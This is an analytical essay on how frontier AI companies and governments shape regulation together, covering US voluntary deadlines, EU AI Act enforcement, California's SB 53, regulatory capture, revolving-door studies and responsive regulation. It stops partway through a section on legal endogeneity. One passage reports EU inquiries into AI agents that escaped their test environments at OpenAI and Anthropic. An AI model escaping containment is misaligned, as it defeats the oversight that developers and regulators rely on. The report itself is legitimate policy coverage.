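# Frontier AI companies and the state: how they shape regulation together, and why it is little studied

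## Frontier AI companies and the state: who they are and how they deal with each other

On 3 December 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met representatives of six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and set deadlines. By 31 December, the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models, and announce a process for keeping the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance. CNA (2026) reported these terms from a White House statement. No law requires these steps, which put into effect a voluntary accord from September that Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) covers.

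A company that misses one of these dates breaks a promise, and no official can fine it. Still, the companies now have deadlines they did not have before, which they settled in talks with the government. Companies and governments also deal with each other over draft laws, test results, contracts and accidents, and these dealings help determine how regulation works in practice.

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX). The category has no sharp boundary. Nvidia signed the accord too, although its main business is selling the chips other firms use to train their models.

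"The state" is a more misleading term, because it sounds like one actor but covers every public body that deals with the companies: legislatures, regulators, testing institutes, purchasing departments, courts and security agencies. These bodies often have different aims and sometimes fight each other. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal funding, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), who are lawyers in private practice. California's law on frontier developers still took effect three weeks later. Even a single government can have competing aims. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe British ministers who want AI to produce economic growth and better public services but also want to contain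 its risks.

Socio-legal research is the empirical study of how people and organisations make, interpret, obey and enforce law. A socio-legal researcher studying the December meeting would want to know who proposed the dates, what the companies refused, and what an auditor gets to see once inside. Most writing on AI regulation is instead about what the law ought to be. Ritchie and colleagues do some of both. They trace the history of British policy from published documents, then propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. The proposal may well be good, but it doesn't cover how a company would behave towards such a regulator. To learn that, a reader needs research by someone who has watched companies and regulators at work.

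### The roles of the state

The state deals with frontier AI companies in at least six roles: lawmaker, tester, customer, promoter, enforcer and adversary. One company can face several of these roles within a few months.

As lawmaker, the state writes rules, usually in close contact with the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed in June 2026. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, added that safety frameworks should be "informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input". Much of the technical expertise on frontier models sits inside the companies that build them, so a lawmaker who follows this advice will ask the regulated firms for help. This raises the old worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest.

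The June order also created a voluntary review in which the federal government tests certain frontier models before their release. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked the Biden order that put safety-reporting duties on developers. PPC Land (2026) called the new review a full circle, although the earlier duties were compulsory. Two public bodies do much of the testing of frontier models: the UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Neither is a regulator, and both depend heavily on agreements with the companies for access.

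The government's role as a customer has grown quickly. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The fact sheet is publicity and gives no contract terms. A department that relies on a supplier's model has a reason to treat the supplier gently, but it can also put pressure on the supplier because it can take its business elsewhere.

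The current US administration advertises its role as a promoter of AI more than any other role. A second White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists removing "onerous regulations" among the aims of the 2025 AI Action Plan and presents the December 2025 order as protection from a costly patchwork of state laws. One week after that order, the Energy Secretary and other officials met with 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, to coordinate a programme for bringing AI into federal science, as Long reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (2025).

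The best place to study enforcement is Brussels, where the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies under the EU AI Act. The office had no power to punish anyone before August 2026, and it spent the preceding year holding what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission describes these talks as the office's first tool of choice and expects them to continue and perhaps intensify, even though the office now has formal powers to use when talks fail. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies do report incidents,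 but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both firms, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

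A state acts as an enforcer when it applies a general rule to whoever breaks it, and as an adversary when it sets out to weaken or exclude a particular company, with or without a rule. Russia acted as an adversary in 2022 when it banned Facebook and Instagram as "extremist organizations". *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) recounts this episode and is one of the few attempts to put all these dealings between states and companies into a single scheme.

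### Singh and Reuel's four-part scheme

States and AI companies are often described as rivals in a zero-sum struggle, and Singh and Reuel object to this. They define power as either side's ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other does in politics, the economy or technology. Each side can use that ability to strengthen or weaken the other, and Singh and Reuel illustrate each of the four resulting combinations with a case.

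The paper's example of a state strengthening companies is the second Trump administration, which repealed Biden's order on AI safety and supported Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by 2029. At one point the paper calls this sum an intended investment by the Department of Energy, but elsewhere it more accurately describes a partnership that includes OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The state's own contribution therefore appears to be much smaller than $500 billion.

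Their example of a state weakening companies is the European Union, whose digital laws raise compliance costs and carry fines. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is their example of a company strengthening a state. It censors its models' answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, as Chinese rules require, and public bodies in China have built its models into their services.

The remaining case, a company weakening a state, is Meta, whose platforms Russian operators used to interfere in the 2016 US election. This is the least convincing of the four cases, because Meta only supplied the channel and the interference involved social media feeds more than frontier models. Singh and Reuel partly concede this when they say they cannot tell whether a company means to undermine a state or is merely used by someone who does. They also admit that they have no measure of how much power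 either side gains or loses, that their cases come only from the great powers and mostly from 2023 to 2025, and that their scheme leaves out how each side responds to the other.

The December meeting shows a further difficulty. The US government could be said to have weakened the six companies by giving them deadlines, or to have strengthened them by letting them help choose the deadlines and perhaps delaying a statute with penalties. Both descriptions fit. Choosing between them would require knowing what the companies planned to do anyway and what Congress would otherwise have passed. No scheme of categories can provide that information, so the scheme is useful mainly as a reminder to look in all four directions.

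### The laws that apply to frontier developers

The EU AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content (European Commission, *Article 53*). Providers of the most advanced models, which count as models "with systemic risk", must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). They must protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The AI Office has been able to enforce all these duties since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*,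 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

Those duties are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets them out in more detail. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Providers that sign and follow it can therefore use it to show the AI Office that they comply, while others have to show this by other means. A provider that opts out of a chapter can't rely on the Code for the duties in that chapter, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Tech Policy Press, while Meta did not, and "X" (that is, Elon Musk's xAI) accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The signatories also have a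 taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to ensure that everyone applies the Code coherently and gives them a regular part in discussions of what it means.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish and maintain a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026, *Zooming in on AI*). The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties from a company that departs from its framework, so the company writes a good part of the standard it must meet.

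New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish how they handle safety, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. An office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can sue them. Illinois also has a frontier AI statute, SB 315.

### The claim that research is thin

People who follow the dealings between frontier AI companies and public bodies often say that hardly anyone has studied them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that the office's powers "have received surprisingly little detailed analysis". That remark concerns legal analysis, which a lawyer can do from the text of the Act. We still need to test the claim that there is little empirical research on how these companies and public bodies actually deal with each other.

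Whether the claim is true depends largely on which studies count. A sensible rule is to count a study if it is based on observing the dealings or their effects. Interviewing the officials and company staff who took part would qualify, as would comparing what companies asked for with the final text, or checking whether companies did what a law or a promise required. A design for a better regulator would not count, even if its designers know the field well, and neither would a commentary on what a statute means. Singh and Reuel's study falls just outside, because they sort events that others have reported and observe none themselves.

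The rule also applies strictly to journalism. Virkkunen admitted to four journalists in Lisbon that Brussels sometimes learns of incidents from the newspapers. This is valuable evidence, but it is one official's account of her own office. Researchers would also ask the staff who read the incident reports, and the people at OpenAI and Anthropic who decide what goes into them.

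## Regulatory capture and the statistical studies that test for it

When AI companies help set the deadlines for their own safety measures, as six did in December 2026, people readily suspect regulatory capture. Political scientists in the 1950s were already describing American agencies that served the industries they regulated, but they had no general theory of why this happened. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed one in 1971. Social scientists have since tested parts of his well-known theory by studying patent examiners, nursing-home inspectors, lobbyists and banks, with mixed results.

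### Why a small industry can beat a large public

Stigler (1971) analysed regulation as if it were a product, with supply and demand. Industries demand it because the state can compel people to pay and obey, which no company can do. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, set out the four things an industry may want from that power: subsidies, control over who may enter the market, rules about products that compete with or complement its own, and fixed prices. Established firms usually prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it.

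The supply side explains why politicians go along. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers three dollars a year and brings five companies $40 million each. The public loses $300 million and the companies gain $200 million, so the country is poorer overall. But no consumer will read a draft regulation to save three dollars, and few would help a campaign against it, since they would benefit from its success whether or not they helped. Each company, by contrast, could spend several million dollars supporting the rule and still gain far more than it spent. A politician who backs the rule loses hardly any votes and gains the companies' support, which can include campaign money, jobs for party members and help in getting voters to the polls.

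Stigler concluded that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit, but he wrote that even large industries fail to get all they want. In 1976, Sam Peltzman put the theory into mathematical form and showed that a regulator seeking the most political support will give consumers something too.

Events soon went against the stronger reading. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, removing some of the barriers that the theory predicted incumbents would defend. It also adopted new environmental rules over industry's objections. Carrigan and Coglianese treat these as limits on Stigler's claim rather than refutations, which seems fair. The theory gives a reason to expect industry influence, but not a way to determine how much there is in a given case.

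Frontier AI looks like a clear example of concentrated gains, since a few companies have enormous stakes in rules that most voters will never read. But some of the new laws don't look like the entry barriers that Stigler expected incumbents to want. California's SB 53, for example, exempts smaller developers from its main duties. The large companies may still have obtained a weaker law than they would otherwise have faced, but showing that would take different evidence from showing that a law keeps out competitors.

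### Influence through information and shared outlook

Stigler's companies buy influence with money and votes. Later scholars described ways to gain it that involve no payment at all.

In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner named one form of regulatory capture "information capture". An American agency that writes a rule must consider every significant comment it receives, because a court may strike the rule down if it doesn't. No law limits how much anyone can submit, so an industry with its own scientists and lawyers can send in thousands of pages of technical argument that the agency has to work through. Citizens' groups can't afford to keep up and eventually stop trying, which leaves the agency settling the details with the industry alone. This can happen even if everything the industry submitted is true.

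Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects something similar in AI. He writes that where risks are hard to measure, regulators find it hard not to defer to firms' expertise. A frontier AI company may also be the only one to have tested an unreleased model. It can therefore influence a regulator by withholding information, which Wagner's account does not emphasise, as well as by sending too much.

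James Kwak, another law professor, described "cultural capture" in 2013, with American bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis in mind. He suggested that officials adopt an industry's views when they see its people as members of their own group, look up to them, and meet them often. An official captured in this way sincerely believes that the industry's position is good for the public, which makes cultural capture difficult to study. There is no transaction to discover, and the official will truthfully deny having done anyone a favour. Still, the idea is plausible for AI, where a regulator that wants people who understand frontier models may have to recruit them from the companies or from the same university groups that supply the companies.

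### What would prove capture

Because these channels are so varied, almost any friendly contact between officials and firms can look like capture. People who allege capture often show only that the industry likes the result. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). The accuser must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift.

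Stigler's own evidence illustrates the problem. In the 1930s, American states set limits on the weight of trucks. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, and Stigler found stricter limits in states where railway freight travelled shorter distances. This suggested that the railways had obtained protection where they needed it most. But according to Carrigan and Coglianese, Carpenter pointed out that population density could produce the same pattern. In a thinly populated state, goods have to travel further by rail, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people. A legislature that cared only about public safety might therefore allow heavy trucks in the states where railway journeys were long.

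Strict limits in the crowded states would have pleased the railways under either explanation. To choose between the two, a researcher would need to know what the railways asked for, what legislators had planned before they asked, and what changed afterwards.

An agency's gentle treatment of a familiar firm is just as ambiguous. If inspectors have repeatedly found that a company follows the rules, they may sensibly spend their time on newcomers instead. Carrigan and Coglianese give this as an example of how an economist who assumes that officials act out of self-interest could mistake public service for capture.

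Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, goes further and doubts that the word "capture" is useful at all. She argues that firms usually have information nobody else has, and that they share it more willingly with a friendly regulator. Her main example is an American programme that lets airlines and their staff report safety problems to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without punishment. Airlines liked the programme, but it also produced about 900,000 reports, many on problems the FAA could not have learned of otherwise. Reiss does not claim that the programme caused the fall in fatal accidents, since many other things changed too.

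Reiss also uses the FAA as an example of closeness doing harm. An inspector warned about cracks in Southwest Airlines' planes as early as 2003, but nothing happened for years because a senior FAA inspector was on such good terms with the airline's managers. FAA staff also told Southwest when inspections were coming. Reiss concludes that researchers should find out when closeness helps and when it harms, but her article, which she calls a thought piece, offers no new data on that question.

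I would keep the word "capture", though she drops it, but in the case of AI her point is a problem for Carpenter and Moss's demand for an account of the public interest.

Nobody yet knows how much testing a frontier model needs before release. If a testing requirement disappears from a draft law after companies object, the companies may have weakened a good rule or corrected a bad one. Interviews with policy experts and counts of press reports can show where people suspect capture in AI, but they rarely establish which of the two happened.

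### Officials and their future employers

The revolving door is easier to study statistically than shared outlook, because job changes leave records. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a working paper by Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018, revised 2024), provides the best evidence that the revolving door alters decisions. They studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether inventors get patents. Many examiners leave for law firms that file patent applications, where a newly hired patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000 a year, compared with roughly $75,000 to $104,000 for an examiner with two years' experience.

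Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision with a simple equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is the protection that the examiner gives a firm's application, and x is how much the examiner wants to work for that firm. Together, η and ε are the protection that the examiner thinks the application deserves. Capture means that θ is greater than zero, so that wanting the job makes the examiner more generous. But η may rise along with x, in which case the records would look like favouritism even if θ were zero. For example, an examiner who sees excellent applications from one law firm may approve them on their merits and then apply for a job there out of admiration.

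The patent office is a good place to address this difficulty. It assigns applications to specialised groups, and within each group their allocation to examiners is close to random, so examiners can't pick easy cases from the firms they like. Supervisors sign off on most decisions with little scrutiny. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over one million applications, 63 percent of them successful, to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. They could then compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms, while accounting for some firms doing better with every examiner.

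Patent examiners who later left for a law firm had granted patents to that firm more often, by 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points depending on the statistical controls. They also favoured other firms that might have hired them. With the strictest controls, their grant rate was 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer.

Admiration for a particular firm's work would not easily explain that, and further checks support the same conclusion. The gap in favour of the future employer averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth but 16 points in years of strong growth, when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office did not.

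The favoured patents were also worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often, and citations are a common but rough measure of quality. This comes close to showing the shift away from the public interest that Carpenter and Moss describe. The study offers less evidence that the industry acted deliberately. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results don't imply an explicit bargain, since an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone who might soon offer them a job.

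This method would not work for frontier AI, though the motive could easily be as strong, since an official who leaves might join the regulated company itself rather than a law firm that represents it. The method needs thousands of similar decisions, each made by an identifiable official, and it needs firms where that official does not hope to work. An AI regulator makes a small number of decisions, usually in teams, about a handful of companies. If an official would gladly work for any of them, no firm is left to serve as the comparison.

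Studies of other agencies do not all agree with this one. Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge that earlier work on bank examiners tended not to find capture, and that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hired its harsher prosecutors. Officials can attract private employers by being tough as well as by being lenient. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise reports that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door vary with the agency.

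An older study suggests that officials' opinions may tell us little about their conduct, which is another reason for caution. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) used data from Australian nursing-home inspectors and found that capture took several forms. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and some lacked toughness. These attitudes did not reliably go together.

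These attitudes also had different causes. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Identification and sympathy were associated with hoping to get an industry job, not with having held one. But neither attitudes nor career histories explained much about how toughly inspectors enforced the rules. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency over time, so an agency could become less tough even if no individual inspector's attitudes changed.

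The weak link between attitudes and enforcement may be compatible with the patent study, although the two seem to conflict. Makkai and Braithwaite asked which inspectors were tougher in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether an examiner was more lenient with particular firms. An inspector of average toughness could be lenient with a nursing home where she hoped to work, and a comparison between inspectors would miss it.

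This design would suit a small industry better than the patent study's design, because it compares officials rather than firms. A researcher could ask the staff of the EU's AI Office or a testing institute about their careers, hopes and views, and record who leaves. Relating their answers to enforcement would be much harder, because there are so few enforcement decisions. Without that step, a survey showing that AI officials sympathise with the companies would be weak evidence of capture.

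### What contacts are worth, and what self-reported numbers hide

Lobbyists also pass through the revolving door, but they profit from existing relationships, whereas examiners hope to form new ones. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen measured the value of such relationships in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012). When a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24 percent on average and stayed down.

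The comparison is clever because the lobbyist keeps the same skill and knowledge of Congress when the senator leaves, but loses a contact. The drop in revenue therefore estimates how much clients were paying for that contact. It does not show that they got anything for their money. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that studies of lobbying often can't observe the policy outcome. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the drop is evidence that clients tried to influence policy, but not that policy changed.

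Disclosure rules in the United States are the obstacle to a similar study of AI. Outside lobbying firms report their income from each client, but a company with its own lobbyists reports only its total lobbying spending. If an official with close ties to an in-house lobbyist at OpenAI or Google left the government, the public record would not show how much that contact had been worth. The small number of frontier companies would not prevent such a study, since many lobbyists may work for one company.

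In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied a case that resembles AI regulation more closely, in which the regulator let firms measure the risk that determined how strict their own requirements would be. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' capital so that it can absorb losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could use its own statistical models, subject to its supervisor's approval, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant that the bank needed less capital.

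German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so Behn and his colleagues could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the older, simpler rules. In an early version of the paper, they reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Loans under the banks' models defaulted more often, even though the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk but did not report it to the supervisor. In the later version, they found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it.

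The study shows how banks responded to a rule that relied on their own numbers. It doesn't show that they obtained the rule by lobbying, so it is not evidence of capture in Stigler's sense. The parallel with AI is fairly direct, because under a typical safety framework a company tests its own model for dangerous capabilities, and the results determine which safeguards it must apply. A company that reports a lower risk can release its model sooner and at less cost.

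But Behn and his colleagues could check the banks' estimates against whether thousands of borrowers repaid. AI companies estimate the risk of catastrophes that may never happen, so researchers have no record of outcomes to show that an estimate was too low. The nearest substitute would be to have an independent tester assess the same model and compare the results with the company's. There are too few companies and models for a regression, so this would produce a set of case studies, but it would still be worth knowing if companies repeatedly reported lower risks than the tester did.

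### Capture as a reason not to regulate

Some writers treat the risk of capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. Ball makes this argument even though he wants some form of oversight for frontier companies. He accepts that these companies would shape the rules, often without corruption, through ordinary contact with officials. But he worries at least as much about lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and other well-organised professions whose income AI threatens. A single regulator with general power over AI would give them all one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

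He proposes instead that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by their users. The bodies would compete with each other under government supervision.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that concentrated benefits and diffuse costs will let the largest technology companies shape any statute aimed at them, and he would leave most problems to the general law of contract, fraud and injury. He cites Stigler for the view that industry generally acquires its regulation. Stigler's evidence is too limited to support that general claim, since he tested only two kinds of regulation, truck weights and occupational licences, and called his own results for licensing "not robust".

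But an industry can use the charge of capture to avoid rules altogether. Stigler's logic applies equally to the absence of a rule. If a safety rule would cost five companies a great deal and protect each member of the public a little, the companies will organise against it and the public will not. Those companies then have good reason to warn that regulators are easy to capture. Ball himself says that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. This weakens the case that they seek regulation for their own benefit, but leaves open whether they lobby for less of it.

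An argument isn't wrong just because a company benefits from it, but the alternatives have to face the same test. Ball's private certifiers would need developers to choose them, so a developer might look for the most lenient one. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards against it, but whether they would work is an empirical question, as it is for a public regulator. Large companies also have an advantage in court, because they can afford far more litigation than most of the people who might sue them.

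ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against treating evidence of capture as a case against all regulation. Politically distorted regulation is worse than the problem it addresses in some cases, but not in all.

The researchers who measured the revolving door are cautious even about much smaller remedies. Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend limits on where examiners may work after they leave, because such limits could discourage talented people from joining the patent office. Examiners who later left for law firms granted patents that received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents, except where a future or prospective employer was involved. Makkai and Braithwaite call restrictions on movement between industry and regulator a flawed policy and recommend dealing instead with the situations in which capture occurs. For an AI regulator, that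 might mean keeping an official who is seeking a job at Anthropic away from Anthropic's files.

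## How regulators and firms settle what a law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but it doesn't define what level is adequate. A company's engineers and lawyers have to choose one, and officials then accept it or object. The two sides settle what the law requires in practice through many such exchanges.

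Capture theory treats these exchanges mainly as a danger. John Braithwaite, who studied Australian nursing-home inspectors with Toni Makkai, also saw them as the ordinary way to get firms to obey a law. He and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres developed this view into responsive regulation, a theory of how regulators should behave.

### The enforcement pyramid

When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote *Responsive Regulation* (1992), most regulators believed in persuading firms, and most scholars of regulation believed in punishing them. The scholars tended to think industry had captured the regulators, who tended to think the scholars had no idea how to get results.

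Ayres and Braithwaite rejected both positions because firms have mixed motives. In his fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite met managers who made costly improvements even where the state never prosecuted anyone. They said they did so because it was the law or because they agreed with the inspector. He also met managers who cared about little except money, and many who behaved well one month and badly the next. An inspector insults a conscientious manager and loses her help by threatening her, but gets cheated if he trusts a cynical one.

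The inspector usually can't tell in advance which kind of manager she is facing. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend that she start with persuasion, turn to punishment if the firm takes advantage of her, and forgive the firm once it reforms. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat. It also takes fewer resources than prosecuting everyone, since a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

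The penalties should rise in steps, which Ayres and Braithwaite draw as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the broad base, where an inspector explains the problem and asks the firm to fix it. A firm that keeps refusing faces a warning letter, then a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown and, at the top, permanent loss of its licence.

The middle steps make the regulator's threats believable. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will rarely dare to use it, and the station knows this. The steps also discourage stalling. Even when compliance is cheap, a firm may hold out for better terms, but it has less to gain from waiting if the penalties keep growing.

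The most severe sanctions, at the top of the pyramid, matter even if the regulator almost never uses them. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the government could credibly threaten the 5 percent. Bowles based these figures on his impression as an administrator. In a study of 96 regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky later found a group of Australian agencies that fitted the idea. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over a private bank, and the broadcasting tribunal could close a station, but these agencies rarely or never used such powers and relied on quiet pressure.

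Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the Australian data can't show whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency may also leave its powers unused because the industry has captured it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether this is the reason. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime, but he is assessing an approach he helped develop.

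The EU's AI Office has had something like a pyramid since August 2026, because it can now fine companies as well as talk to them. If the theory is right, its compliance dialogues should get more from companies now than they did a year ago.

A regulator without strong powers can bluff for a while. British water-pollution inspectors, whom Keith Hawkins studied in the 1980s, knew that the courts' fines were tiny, so they emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court. This works until a firm with good lawyers tests the threat, and frontier AI companies have very good lawyers. A real threat is also hard to maintain, because strong sanctions are expensive and demand a lot of the state, as Braithwaite (2005) wrote in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*. He had poor countries in mind, but a small office regulating some of the richest companies in the world has a similar problem.

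### Why a firm in a hurry may not comply

A small repeated game makes the role of the threat clearer. The numbers are only an illustration and describe no real company.

Suppose that a firm can gain 4 once by evading a rule. The regulator then stops cooperating, which costs the firm 1 in every later round. The firm cares less about later rounds than about the present one, so it multiplies a loss one round away by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, a loss two rounds away by d², and so on. Its later losses are then worth

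d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d)

The firm complies if this sum exceeds 4, which happens when d is above 0.8. It would therefore comply at d = 0.9, where the sum is 9, but evade at d = 0.7, where the sum is about 2.3.

Ayres and Braithwaite, following the political scientist John Scholz, point out that d depends on how likely the firm thinks another round is, as well as on how patient it is. Suppose the firm with d = 0.9 comes to see a one-in-five chance, each round, that the game will end. Its effective discount factor falls to 0.72, the later losses shrink to about 2.6, and the firm does better by evading.

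An AI developer might reason like this if it expects the race to build the most capable systems to end soon and leave the winner too rich or powerful for a fine to matter. It might also do so if it expects to run out of money, or expects a court to strike down the state law it is breaking. A firm doesn't have to be unusually greedy to think this way if it expects that either it or the regulator won't be around for the later rounds.

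A weak regulator can also lead a firm to evade. If the patient firm with d = 0.9 thinks the regulator will impose the loss only half the time, its expected losses fall from 9 to 4.5, and it still complies, though narrowly. If it thinks the regulator will act one time in four, they fall to 2.25 and it evades. A regulator could keep the hurried firm with d = 0.7 compliant by raising the loss in each round from 1 to anything above about 1.7. Governments that expect a short race therefore need heavier penalties than they would for banks or nursing homes, and need to apply them quickly.

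The game leaves out a good deal. Its regulator never forgives. A tit-for-tat regulator would, so the firm would lose less by evading. The game also assumes that the firm cares only about money, an assumption that Braithwaite's fieldwork led him to reject. Some companies would comply at d = 0.7 because the people in charge think they should, though a regulator would be unwise to count on that.

### Public-interest groups as a third party

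Repeated dealings make cooperation worthwhile, but they also make capture easier. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, regulators were more cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from the industry. Frontier AI regulation involves few companies in a single industry almost by definition, and it could easily acquire the other two features. These conditions also favour corruption, because each side has time to learn whether it can trust the other with an improper favour.

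A government can rotate its inspectors or give them less discretion, but either remedy also makes cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party, which they call tripartism. A public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. If the regulator let a violation pass, the group could act on its own or expose the regulator. The simplest example is workplace safety, where an elected union representative can accompany the inspector, read the report and challenge a decision not to prosecute. Most Australian states had moved in this direction by 1992.

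The firm could capture the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to compete for the seat and members to be able to vote their representatives out. An early critique, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argued that the two had underestimated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals were therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

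Ayres and Braithwaite want to keep some sympathy between regulator and firm. In an example they take from Scholz, a factory finds its own way of reducing pollution and removes 100 tons of sulphur for $2 million. If the inspector then insists on the equipment in the rulebook as well, the factory removes 125 tons but pays $4 million. Next time it will do only what the rulebook demands, removing 75 tons for $3 million, which is worse for both sides than where they began. An inspector with some sympathy for the factory would have left it alone. But an inspector with too much sympathy will also overlook cheating, and then the factory removes only 50 tons and pays $1 million. The third party is there to prevent such excessive sympathy.

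Tripartism would be difficult to apply to frontier AI. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that it fails where the weaker party lacks power and information, and few citizens' groups employ anyone who can evaluate a frontier model. The state could pay for experts, as Ayres and Braithwaite suggest. A harder problem is that a regulator's files might describe how to break into a company's systems or how a model helped a tester with a dangerous task. Tripartism requires giving a group and all its members access to such files, which would be reckless. A small number of vetted outsiders could see them instead, but the public would have to trust those outsiders.

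### How firms' own practices come to define the law

Responsive regulation assumes that regulators can recognise compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that officials and judges get much of their idea of compliance from the organisations they are supposed to judge. She called this process legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes from inside the field it governs.

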